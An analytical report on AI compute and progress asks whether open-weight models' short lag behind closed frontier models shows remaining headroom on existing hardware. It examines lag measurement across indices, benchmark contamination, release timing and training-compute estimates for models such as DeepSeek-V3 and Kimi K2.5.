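# Does the short lag of open-weight AI models show that capability can still rise on existing hardware and methods?

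## What the lag is supposed to show

Training a large language model produces a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run, though the training data and code may stay private. Other developers offer *closed models*, keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access through an app or a programming interface. In recent years, closed models have usually held the *frontier*, which is the best capability of any publicly released model at a given date. The *lag* is the time open-weight models take to reach the same level. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at four months.

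The lag is interesting because many open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, which came close to OpenAI's closed model o1 on some tests, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Training o1 may have taken 4 × 10^25, though Epoch calls this figure a speculative guess.

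Gregory Allen noted in testimony to the US House science committee that many commentators in the United States and China took DeepSeek's efficiency as evidence that American limits on chip exports had failed. The broader argument is that if a developer with a tenth of the compute can nearly match the best model in the world within months, then current methods must leave a lot of capability unused, and the leading developers could go a good deal further without buying more chips. On this view, a lack of ideas holds AI back more than a lack of hardware does. Some policies depend on whether that is right. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, points out that rules that cover only large training runs stop working once a dangerous model can be trained on a small cluster that nobody monitors.

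### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability each operation produces. The name is slightly misleading because better training data also raises this efficiency. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the improvement.

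Multiplying the two gives *effective compute*:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A = 1. Say a leading developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the base year, so that E is also 10^25. A year later, better methods have raised A to 4. The same 10^25 FLOP now yields E = 4 × 10^25, as much as a run four times larger would have yielded in the base year. Alternatively, the developer can match last year's capability using only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the same trade-off in dollars, with an innovation that doubles efficiency letting a developer reach a score of 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

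*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, fits badly into this formula. Suppose the largest run anywhere has used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation can let a much smaller run reach roughly the same capability. In the data this looks like a rise in A, but Epoch AI notes that distillation does not let a second run of 10^25 FLOP reach anything higher.

### The inference, premise by premise

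Written out, the argument from the lag needs four premises.

1. Open-weight models match the frontier within months.
2. They do so with much less training compute than the models they match.
3. They do so by their own methods, without borrowing capability from the leaders' models.
4. What works for catching up also works at the frontier.

Therefore there is *headroom*: capability that developers could still gain with hardware and training methods that already exist.

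A short lag on its own is very weak evidence for that conclusion, because it could occur even if nobody's methods ever improved. Suppose the leader trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in January, and a rival finishes an equally large cluster in the spring, runs the same recipe and releases its model in May. The lag is four months, though A has been 1 throughout. Only the compute comparison in premise 2 rules out this possibility.

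Premise 3 matters because the compute figure usually given for a distilled model covers only its own training run, not the run that produced its teacher. A follower can therefore look ten times more efficient than the leader even though it depends on all the computation that went into the leader's model.

People most often leave premise 4 unstated, though the argument depends on it most. A follower can invent a method that saves a great deal of compute but is still of no use to a leader. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

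### Three things that "gains are still available" can mean

People who say that the lag shows remaining gains may have any of these claims in mind:

- Trailing developers can still rise to today's frontier.
- Developers can train a model with today's best capability for less compute than it took the first time.
- The leaders could pass today's frontier on the chips they already have.

The lag is direct evidence that trailing developers can improve their models. Because they have done this repeatedly, they will probably do it again unless their access to chips or to the leaders' models changes. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it could be true even if the frontier had stopped advancing.

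Finding out whether today's capability can be reached with less compute requires comparing training runs, not just measuring the lag in months. The evidence that it can is fairly good, at least for modest levels of capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest model that reached a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. Among major developers, the compute used to train such a model fell 50-fold in a little over two years. Some of the fall may be due to distillation, which their regression does not separate out. The source of the saving may not matter much to someone worried about dangerous models spreading, but it does matter for whether the frontier can still advance.

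Headroom means that the leaders could pass today's frontier on existing chips. That claim is two inferential steps from the lag, and it needs premise 4 in addition to everything else. It is easy to slip from "they caught up with little compute" to "the leaders could therefore shoot ahead" because the formula E = A × C uses the same A for every run, large or small. Whether the real A is the same at every scale is an empirical question.

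### One gain, two effects

There is still a reasonable case for expecting cheap catching up and a rising frontier to go together. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes it with two functions. An AI model's performance p depends on the compute budget b, so p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. The budget depends on the money invested, i, so b = f_h(i), where f_h represents how much computation a dollar buys. Combining them gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, and an improvement in either one has two effects. The investment needed to reach a given performance falls, which the paper calls the *access effect*, and the performance achieved with a given investment rises, which it calls the *performance effect*.

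Their illustration involves a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the other two can train models well beyond X, because the same efficiency gains helped them too.

The same is true of the earlier numbers. When A rises from 1 to 4, a follower with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP reaches E = 10^25, which was the frontier a year before. The leader, still on 10^25 FLOP, reaches 4 × 10^25. The follower stays a year behind as long as A quadruples annually and neither changes its compute. If the world worked like this, the inference from the lag would be sound, because fast catching up would mean equally fast gains for the leaders at constant compute.

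The model needs one adjustment here because Pilz and colleagues count cheaper chips as part of efficiency. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet dataset fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, partly because chips got cheaper. Further gains on existing chips can come only from f_a.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, keeps their spending constant, and uses only models they trained themselves, though the paper later relaxes these assumptions. In practice, the leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which lengthens the lag. Developers also release weights and sell access to their models, which shortens it. Amodei's account of the leaders' behaviour closely fits the performance effect. He says companies put all the savings from better methods into smarter models, and he added in an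 interview with ChinaTalk that spending on better models has outpaced the fall in costs.

A rough calculation suggests that the equal-gains story cannot fully explain the lag. Suppose followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, use equally good methods, and trail by four months. Effective compute must then grow tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, A must rise roughly 250-fold a year. *The Closing Window* collects estimates of A's growth that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The tenfold gap and the four months come from different comparisons, so the exact result is unreliable, but the mismatch is large enough to need an explanation. The compute gap between models that really match may be smaller than tenfold, or the tests may overstate the followers' capability. The followers may also be getting help from the leaders'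 models. Or their methods may be better than the leaders', which is what the inference requires.

Pilz and colleagues write that if performance on a task cannot go much higher, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and the followers get closer to the leaders. We would therefore also expect a short lag if the leaders had little room left to improve. General capability shows little sign of reaching a ceiling so far. But models regularly reach the ceiling on individual benchmarks, and a lag measured on a test where every model scores near the maximum will be short for that reason alone.

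### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Because one effect can occur without the other, this report uses two terms for the rate of improvement. *Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. *Frontier progress* is the yearly gain in efficiency at the largest scale, which lets the leaders reach new capabilities.

Catch-up progress is much easier to observe than frontier progress. A researcher picks a capability level, lists the models that reach it, and tracks how the compute used by the smallest training run among them falls over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets its estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year this way. Observing frontier progress directly would require leading developers to use their newest methods with only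 as much compute as an earlier year's largest run, which they rarely do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracks the fall in compute at fixed capability, and also tries to approximate frontier progress by tracking the rise in capability among models trained with similar amounts of compute. Few models were available for the analysis.

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, premise 4 holds if a new method shifts the whole line left by the same distance, because catch-up progress and frontier progress are then equal. If the line tilts, the method cuts the compute needed by a different factor at 10^23 FLOP than at 10^26. If the new method is distillation, the line shifts only up to the capability that some teacher model has already reached.

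### The compute view and the ideas view

Mertens and colleagues clearly hold the compute view. They fitted a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using training compute, release period and developer to explain performance. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Over the period, the compute behind the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Away from the frontier, the compute needed to reach a given score fell sharply. So in their data, followers catch up using much less compute while the leaders advance mainly by scale, and premise 4 fails when both are true.

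Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present the strongest form of this view in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, arguing that much of algorithmic progress is a product of growing compute. They retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and found that most saved little compute. Two innovations accounted for 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, that the study could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute. These were the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both produce large savings only in big training runs. If that is right, a freeze on hardware would also stop much of the progress that researchers attribute to better methods. However, the experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion extrapolates from them across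 about five orders of magnitude.

The 80–90% figure also doesn't show how far the leaders would have got with constant compute and the same researchers. Compute rose 5,000-fold in this period while shared efficiency rose 7.5-fold, so any decomposition will attribute most of the progress to compute. Mertens and colleagues expect progress to slow if compute stops growing at its past rate, but they don't say they expect progress to stop. The last top model in their data is GPT-4.5, which came before most of the gains from training models to reason at length. Epoch AI observes that capabilities later improved for about a year without much growth in training compute.

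Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), holds the ideas view. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI had gone through an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He does not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he says there are more companies than ideas. He argues that the decisive experiments of the past were small. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. His deeper argument is that people learn mathematics and programming from far less data than models need. Evolution cannot have prepared them for either subject, so he concludes that a better learning principle exists and that machines could probably use it.

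Patel objected that the transformer became important only after others had tested it at larger and larger scales, and that a company with fifty ideas needs compute to find the good one. Sutskever agreed about the transformer's history and granted that much more compute helps build the very best system, especially when everyone works within the same paradigm. He has a stake in the matter, because SSI has raised far less money than its largest rivals.

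Sutskever thinks today's chips would suffice for much better systems, given methods that nobody has published yet. This supports headroom in a different sense from the one defined above, which requires methods that already exist. Someone could accept all he says about ideas and still expect current methods on current chips to yield little further improvement. Open-weight developers' catching up would be evidence about current methods, but hardly any about undiscovered ones. The two camps disagree about how much the best model would improve if C stayed fixed and researchers kept working.

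This report first examines the length of the lag, which depends on which tests one trusts. It then covers how much compute went into the open models that truly match the leading ones, and how fast efficiency improves, though every estimate of that rate has wide errors. Gains that followers copied from the leaders have to be subtracted from the rate. The report then considers whether the remainder carries over to the frontier, what happens to followers who run short of compute, and how fast capability would rise if the hardware stopped growing.

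## How to measure how far open-weight models trail

Published figures for the lag run from about two months to well over a year. The people who measure it use different tests, count from different dates and disagree about what counts as a match. Those choices affect what we can infer from the lag, because a developer with little compute that trails by two months is much harder to explain than one that trails by ten.

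### Epoch AI's day-by-day average

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch fits from many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for testing models). Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the *time horizon* measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time.

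For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and searched the record of top scores for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap for that day is the number of days between the two dates, and the average gap over the whole period was four months.

The measured lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. ECI scores are uncertain estimates, so Epoch uses a *bootstrap* to see how far they could move. It builds a new collection of benchmark results by drawing at random from the original collection, putting each result back after drawing it, so some results appear more than once and others are missing. It then recalculates every model's score and repeats the procedure many times. The comparison is *paired*, meaning the open and closed models are scored on the same new collection, so a quirk that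 raises both scores cancels out. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the new collections, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

An open model could therefore score lower than the closed model in 94 draws out of 100 and still count as level. This rule is a sensible way to avoid reporting a gap that might be noise, but it understates the gap's size. Epoch reports that the average gap grows from four months to six if the open model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

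The gap in points also suggests that the lag is closer to six months. Over the same period, open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch has elsewhere estimated that the best score rises by about 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about 6.4 months. Epoch also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If the old relation between scores and METR's time horizon still holds, a model 8 points behind can complete tasks about a third as long as the leader can.

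Epoch AI had earlier calculated an average gap of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight developers are falling behind, because a change in the matching rule moves the 2026 figure by two months.

### Looking back and looking forward

Epoch starts from an open-weight model and looks back for a closed model that matched it. One can also start from a closed model and see how long an open-weight model takes to match it. The two methods can give quite different estimates of the lag from the same scores.

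OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it scores 150.00 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data. The first open-weight model to score higher appears to be Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 151.60 and came out on 20 April 2026. The lag counted forward from GPT-5 is therefore 256 days, or more than eight months. It is shorter when counted back from Kimi K2.6, because the first closed model to reach 151.60 seems to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025, only 153 days, or five months, before Kimi K2.6.

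The two counts differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, which is 1.6 points above GPT-5 and 1.85 points below Gemini 3 Pro, both closed models. The forward count leaves out the first gap, and the backward count leaves out the second. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 151.60 in late September 2025, which would put Kimi K2.6 nearly seven months behind.

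Measuring the lag by looking back also misses leaps by the top closed models. This method finds an older closed model with the same score as the best open-weight model and counts the time between them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of how well a model can build working attacks, into a separate cyber index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. A leap like that immediately widens the gap in points, but it doesn't change the measured lag because the best open-weight model still matches the same older closed model.

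A forward count includes the leap only once some open-weight model has matched it, because until then there is no lag to record. If the average covers only completed matches, it leaves out the capabilities that are hardest for open-weight models to match, and the lag looks shorter than it is. This is a risk for any study that uses thresholds, such as one on the forum LessWrong that covers 17 benchmarks. That study recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model each crossed a given score, which yielded about 110 data points.

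### The position in December 2026

The most recent measurement comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October 2026 to track capability on one continuous scale. The company calculates the index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, which makes it possible to compare models that were given different tests.

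Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

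The rise from 64 days to 93 shows why release-day figures make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly and starts growing again. A lag measured on release day is the lowest point of that cycle, whereas Epoch's daily average also includes the days between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days and Epoch's four months therefore measure different things. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin had forecast that a frontier open model would be released on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open model was three months behind by Raschka's measure.

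Raschka puts the lag at 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for the earlier DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The 130 days go back to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. If R1 matched the full o1, which came out in December, it was about six weeks behind. This may partly explain why the LessWrong study found the smallest gap around R1, while R1's gap is one of the larger ones in Raschka's list.

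Another backward series, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses Artificial Analysis's main score, the Intelligence Index. It covers the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open-weight model. The lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and falls to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Open-weight developers appear to have caught up a great deal.

However, the peak depends heavily on the index. The series pairs DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3 scores 132.34, well above Claude 3 Opus at 126.79. The first closed models to reach its level there appear to be o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both from September 2024, which makes the lag three and a half months. Both comparisons use the same open-weight model and the same backward rule, so the six-month difference comes from the tests and how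 each index combines them. Epoch's own averages show no narrowing since 2023, and there is little evidence for a long-term trend in either direction.

### Llama 3.1 405B, 71 days or 16 months behind

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Epoch's 2024 report on open models put it about 16 months behind, while Raschka puts the lag at 71 days.

Epoch's figure of 16 months counts forward from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to an open-weight model of its class in July 2024. Raschka's figure of 71 days counts back from Llama's release to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first closed model to score as high as Llama did. Llama scored higher than GPT-4, which Raschka's method takes into account.

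Epoch's index, on which Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.05, makes it possible to see how much hangs on the choice of partner:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI score | Llama's lag if this is the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.0 | 497 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 126.8 | 141 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.4 | 71 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 33 days |

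GPT-4's score comes from the May 2026 edition of the index and the others from the October 2025 edition, so small differences between them mean little. All four closed models are within about two points of Llama. Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-4 alone is 12 points wide, so one could argue for matching Llama to any model in the table.

The lags differ so much because the frontier barely moved for a long time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. A two-point gap can amount to a lag of more than a year during such a slow period, but about seven weeks at the recent pace of 15 points a year.

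The 71-day figure may understate the lag, because Raschka's chart begins in May 2024, the month GPT-4o, the model Llama matched, came out. If a closed model had reached Llama's score earlier, say in January 2024, the chart would not show it. Epoch's data offer an indirect check. In the October 2025 edition, no closed model before GPT-4o seems to reach 128.05. Claude 3 Opus comes closest, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 126.16.

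One candidate, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, has no score in that edition. A match with Turbo would make the lag 260 days, but that looks unlikely because GPT-4 held the lead into 2024, unless Epoch counts Turbo as a version of GPT-4. So the start of the series probably did not shorten the measured lag, although the Progress Index may rank these models differently than Epoch's index does.

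The right number depends on the question. Someone who worried in 2023 about everyone having a model like GPT-4 had about 16 months to prepare. The 71-day lag is more useful for judging how far Meta was behind OpenAI in July 2024. By either measure, Llama is weak evidence that capability can still rise on existing hardware and methods, because Epoch estimates that Meta used more compute to train it than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

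### Public and private tests

A *private benchmark* is a test whose questions or answers the owner withholds so that developers cannot train on them. With a public test, a developer can train on the questions or keep adjusting the training until the score goes up. Either way, the score can rise more than the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

This distorts the lag only if open-weight developers do it more than closed ones. Epoch AI thinks they probably do. It cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, "plausibly because they more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks", and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. The LessWrong study found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

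Artificial Analysis added private test sets to its Intelligence Index in September 2026 for the same reason, "to prevent gaming", and dropped GPQA Diamond, a public science exam on which models had reached the ceiling. Version 5 of the index followed on 27 October, with 60% of the weight on tests that have private questions or withheld answers. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

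The 12-point gap understates how far open-weight models trailed, because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had not yet released. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, shows that the best models people could download that day were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Both scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

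Private questions may have revealed weaknesses in the open-weight models, but Artificial Analysis changed several other things at the same time. It removed three tests, added two and revised three more, and many of the new tasks are long and difficult. Artificial Analysis gives 15% of the weight to AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through weeks of simulated office projects with thousands of source files. Another 15% goes to FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the model's changes.

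Open-weight models were already weaker on hard tasks under the old index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put them 6 points behind the leader overall in April, down from about 13 a year earlier. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, however, the three best open-weight models scored between 4% and 12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5. On a difficult test of computer-terminal tasks, they scored 43–46%, against 61%. An index that gives more weight to tasks like these will show a wider gap even if every question is public.

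Open-weight developers also do well on some private tests. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI was planning to release, on AA-Briefcase, where it came second to Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 also came first on a test of automating office software, for which Artificial Analysis now uses tasks that it keeps private. According to Yang, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. The gap is about three tasks out of 132, too small to count as a win, but a model that owed its scores to memorised questions would not be level with Gemini on this test.

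The jump from 3 points to 12 is also not a change over time, as no model got worse in October. Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. A 12-point gap also doesn't translate directly into months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on one of the company's indices and, a week later, 64 days behind on the other. The indices combine their tests differently, and when frontier models improve quickly, a large gap in score can correspond to a short gap in time.

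Private tests are still the better guide to whether capability can rise on existing hardware and methods, because a developer who raises a benchmark score by practising on the benchmark has not found a cheaper way to build a capable model. The LessWrong figure of eight to ten months probably reflects both some of this practice and a real weakness on unfamiliar or difficult work. Both count against the claim that followers have matched the leaders.

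### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag with its own cybersecurity tests. It found that the most capable open-weight model at the time of testing was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. On narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was therefore four months on the narrow tasks and seven months on the ranges.

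So the same model is three months further behind on the longer tasks, which fits the pattern in Artificial Analysis's results. A benchmark of short questions will tend to show a shorter lag than people would find if they gave the models a whole project. Epoch's cyber index, which mostly covers building attacks, showed a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

AISI also reports that the lag has shrunk. Its earlier internal evaluations, of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, found a lag of six to ten months. This is better evidence of narrowing than the indices provide, because one body tested both groups, in a field where a mistake about the lag would have serious consequences. But it covers only one field, and the newer figure comes from one model.

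### Release dates and models that stay private

All of these procedures date a model from its public release. The date when the developer first had the capability is more relevant to the argument about headroom, but outsiders rarely know it. The delays between finishing a model and releasing it would cancel out if open and closed developers waited equally long, but they may not.

The delay before release is partly visible for OpenAI's o3. Epoch gives o3's publication date as 20 December 2024 and the release date of the version it tested as 16 April 2025. These dates are 117 days apart, nearly as long as the whole lag that Epoch measures. The measured lag of any open-weight model matched to o3 is therefore about four months longer if one uses the earlier date.

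Open-weight developers also have delays before release. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro on 27 October, eight days before the weights came out. Using the earlier date gives a lag of 56 days, which is the better measure of what Moonshot AI could build. The later date is more useful for measuring what anyone can download.

Some closed models never reach the general public, so a lag that counts only publicly available models leaves them out. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Raschka's lag counts only public models, and he notes that developers may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private ones. Epoch leaves out models with too few public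 benchmark results, which is its other reason for thinking the true gap is larger. It adds that the leading closed developers hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The more cautious leaders become about releasing their models, the closer open-weight followers appear to be, because the lag is measured from the release date. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January but holds it back until April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is three months, although the follower reached that capability six months after the leader did.

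A pause in releases has an even stronger effect. If every leading developer stopped releasing models for six months while open-weight developers carried on as before, the best public score would stay where it was, open-weight models would catch up, and Epoch's daily gap would fall to zero. This would happen even if the followers became no faster or more efficient. If the leaders kept training in private, the real gap might still be as wide as ever. If they stopped training too, the gap would have closed, but only because the leaders had stopped improving. Either way, the shorter lag would be no evidence of how much capability is left in existing methods.

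### Who runs the open-weight model

One source of error instead makes open-weight models look worse than they are. A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls or has approved, but anyone can host an open-weight model. Some hosts store the weights at lower precision to save money, and some set up the software badly. A tester who uses such a host measures a degraded copy of the model.

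Poor hosting may have lowered some of the open-weight scores in Epoch's data. Epoch tested some open-weight models, including versions of Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, through the hosting companies Fireworks and Together. It also lists tests of all three under the developers' own model names. One of its entries for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a version with weights compressed to eight bits each. None of this proves that the scores suffered, and there is no good estimate of how many weeks poor hosting adds to the measured lag. The effect would have to be large to outweigh held-back models and training aimed at public tests, both of which make the lag look too short.

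### How the lag changes the efficiency puzzle

Six months is a better working estimate of the lag in 2026 than four. Epoch's strict rule gives six months, its points gap gives a little more, and AISI's range is centred on five and a half. A lag of eight to ten months is plausible for difficult or unfamiliar work. On some indices, the best open-weight model trails by about two or three months on the day it comes out.

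These differences look small, but they greatly change what the lag requires of the followers' methods. The table extends the earlier rough calculation to longer lags, again with a tenfold gap in compute and training compute that grows fourfold a year:

| Lag | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth in efficiency that this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1,000-fold | 250-fold |
| 6 months | 100-fold | 25-fold |
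| 8 months | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| 10 months | 16-fold | 4-fold |

A four-month lag would imply a rate of progress far above the range of estimates in *The Closing Window*, which ended at 60-fold a year. A six-month lag would imply a rate towards the high end of that range, and a lag of eight to ten months would imply nothing unusual. Much of the mystery about how followers keep up with so little compute comes from taking the shortest published lag at face value.

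The calculation is just as sensitive to the tenfold gap in compute. If followers had a third of the leaders' compute, even a four-month lag would require efficiency to grow only about sevenfold a year. If they had a thirtieth, a six-month lag would require more than 200-fold growth a year.

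## Comparing the compute behind matching models

The tenfold gap in that calculation was an assumption. To check it, we need to know how much compute went into open-weight models and the closed models they matched. Open-weight developers often publish enough to work out how much compute their models took, but closed developers usually don't.

### Estimating a training run

The standard estimate is

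C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more.

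Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many small networks but run only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters count toward compute. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

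Epoch AI gives the same figure. The formula also matches Epoch's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

When a model is built by further training an earlier one, its total compute includes the earlier model's training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the K2 base model on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding the original run brings the total to 5.9 × 10^24, close to Epoch's figure of 5.8 × 10^24. Counting only the later training would understate K2.5's compute by about half.

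For most closed models, N and D are secret, so outsiders have to infer C from indirect evidence. Epoch therefore labels its entries by confidence. These are its May 2026 figures for five models:

| Model | Access | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 14 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open weights | 26 December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133.1 |
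| Grok 4 | Closed | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open weights | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

The labels seem to describe a model's whole entry, because Epoch AI marks Kimi K2.6 "Confident" but gives no compute figure for it. The estimates also change. The October 2025 edition listed 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and no estimate for GPT-5.

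### Where the estimates run out

The models that matter most for the current lag are mostly missing from this comparison. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model in Epoch's May 2026 data, but Epoch gives no training compute for it, or for Zhipu's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Among closed models that score 147 or more, Grok 4 and GPT-5 seem to be the only ones with compute figures, and both are speculative. Kimi K2.5 may be the only model released in 2026 with both a compute estimate and an ECI score.

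Epoch estimates 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10^24 for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and labels both estimates "Likely". It gives neither model an ECI score, so they can't be matched with other models on that index.

There appears to be no public estimate of Kimi K3's training compute. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would need about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, K3 took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Matching GPT-4's training compute would take about 34 trillion tokens. Epoch's May table is too old to include K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3.

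People who say that open-weight models match the frontier on a tenth of the compute are extrapolating from models that are at least several months old.

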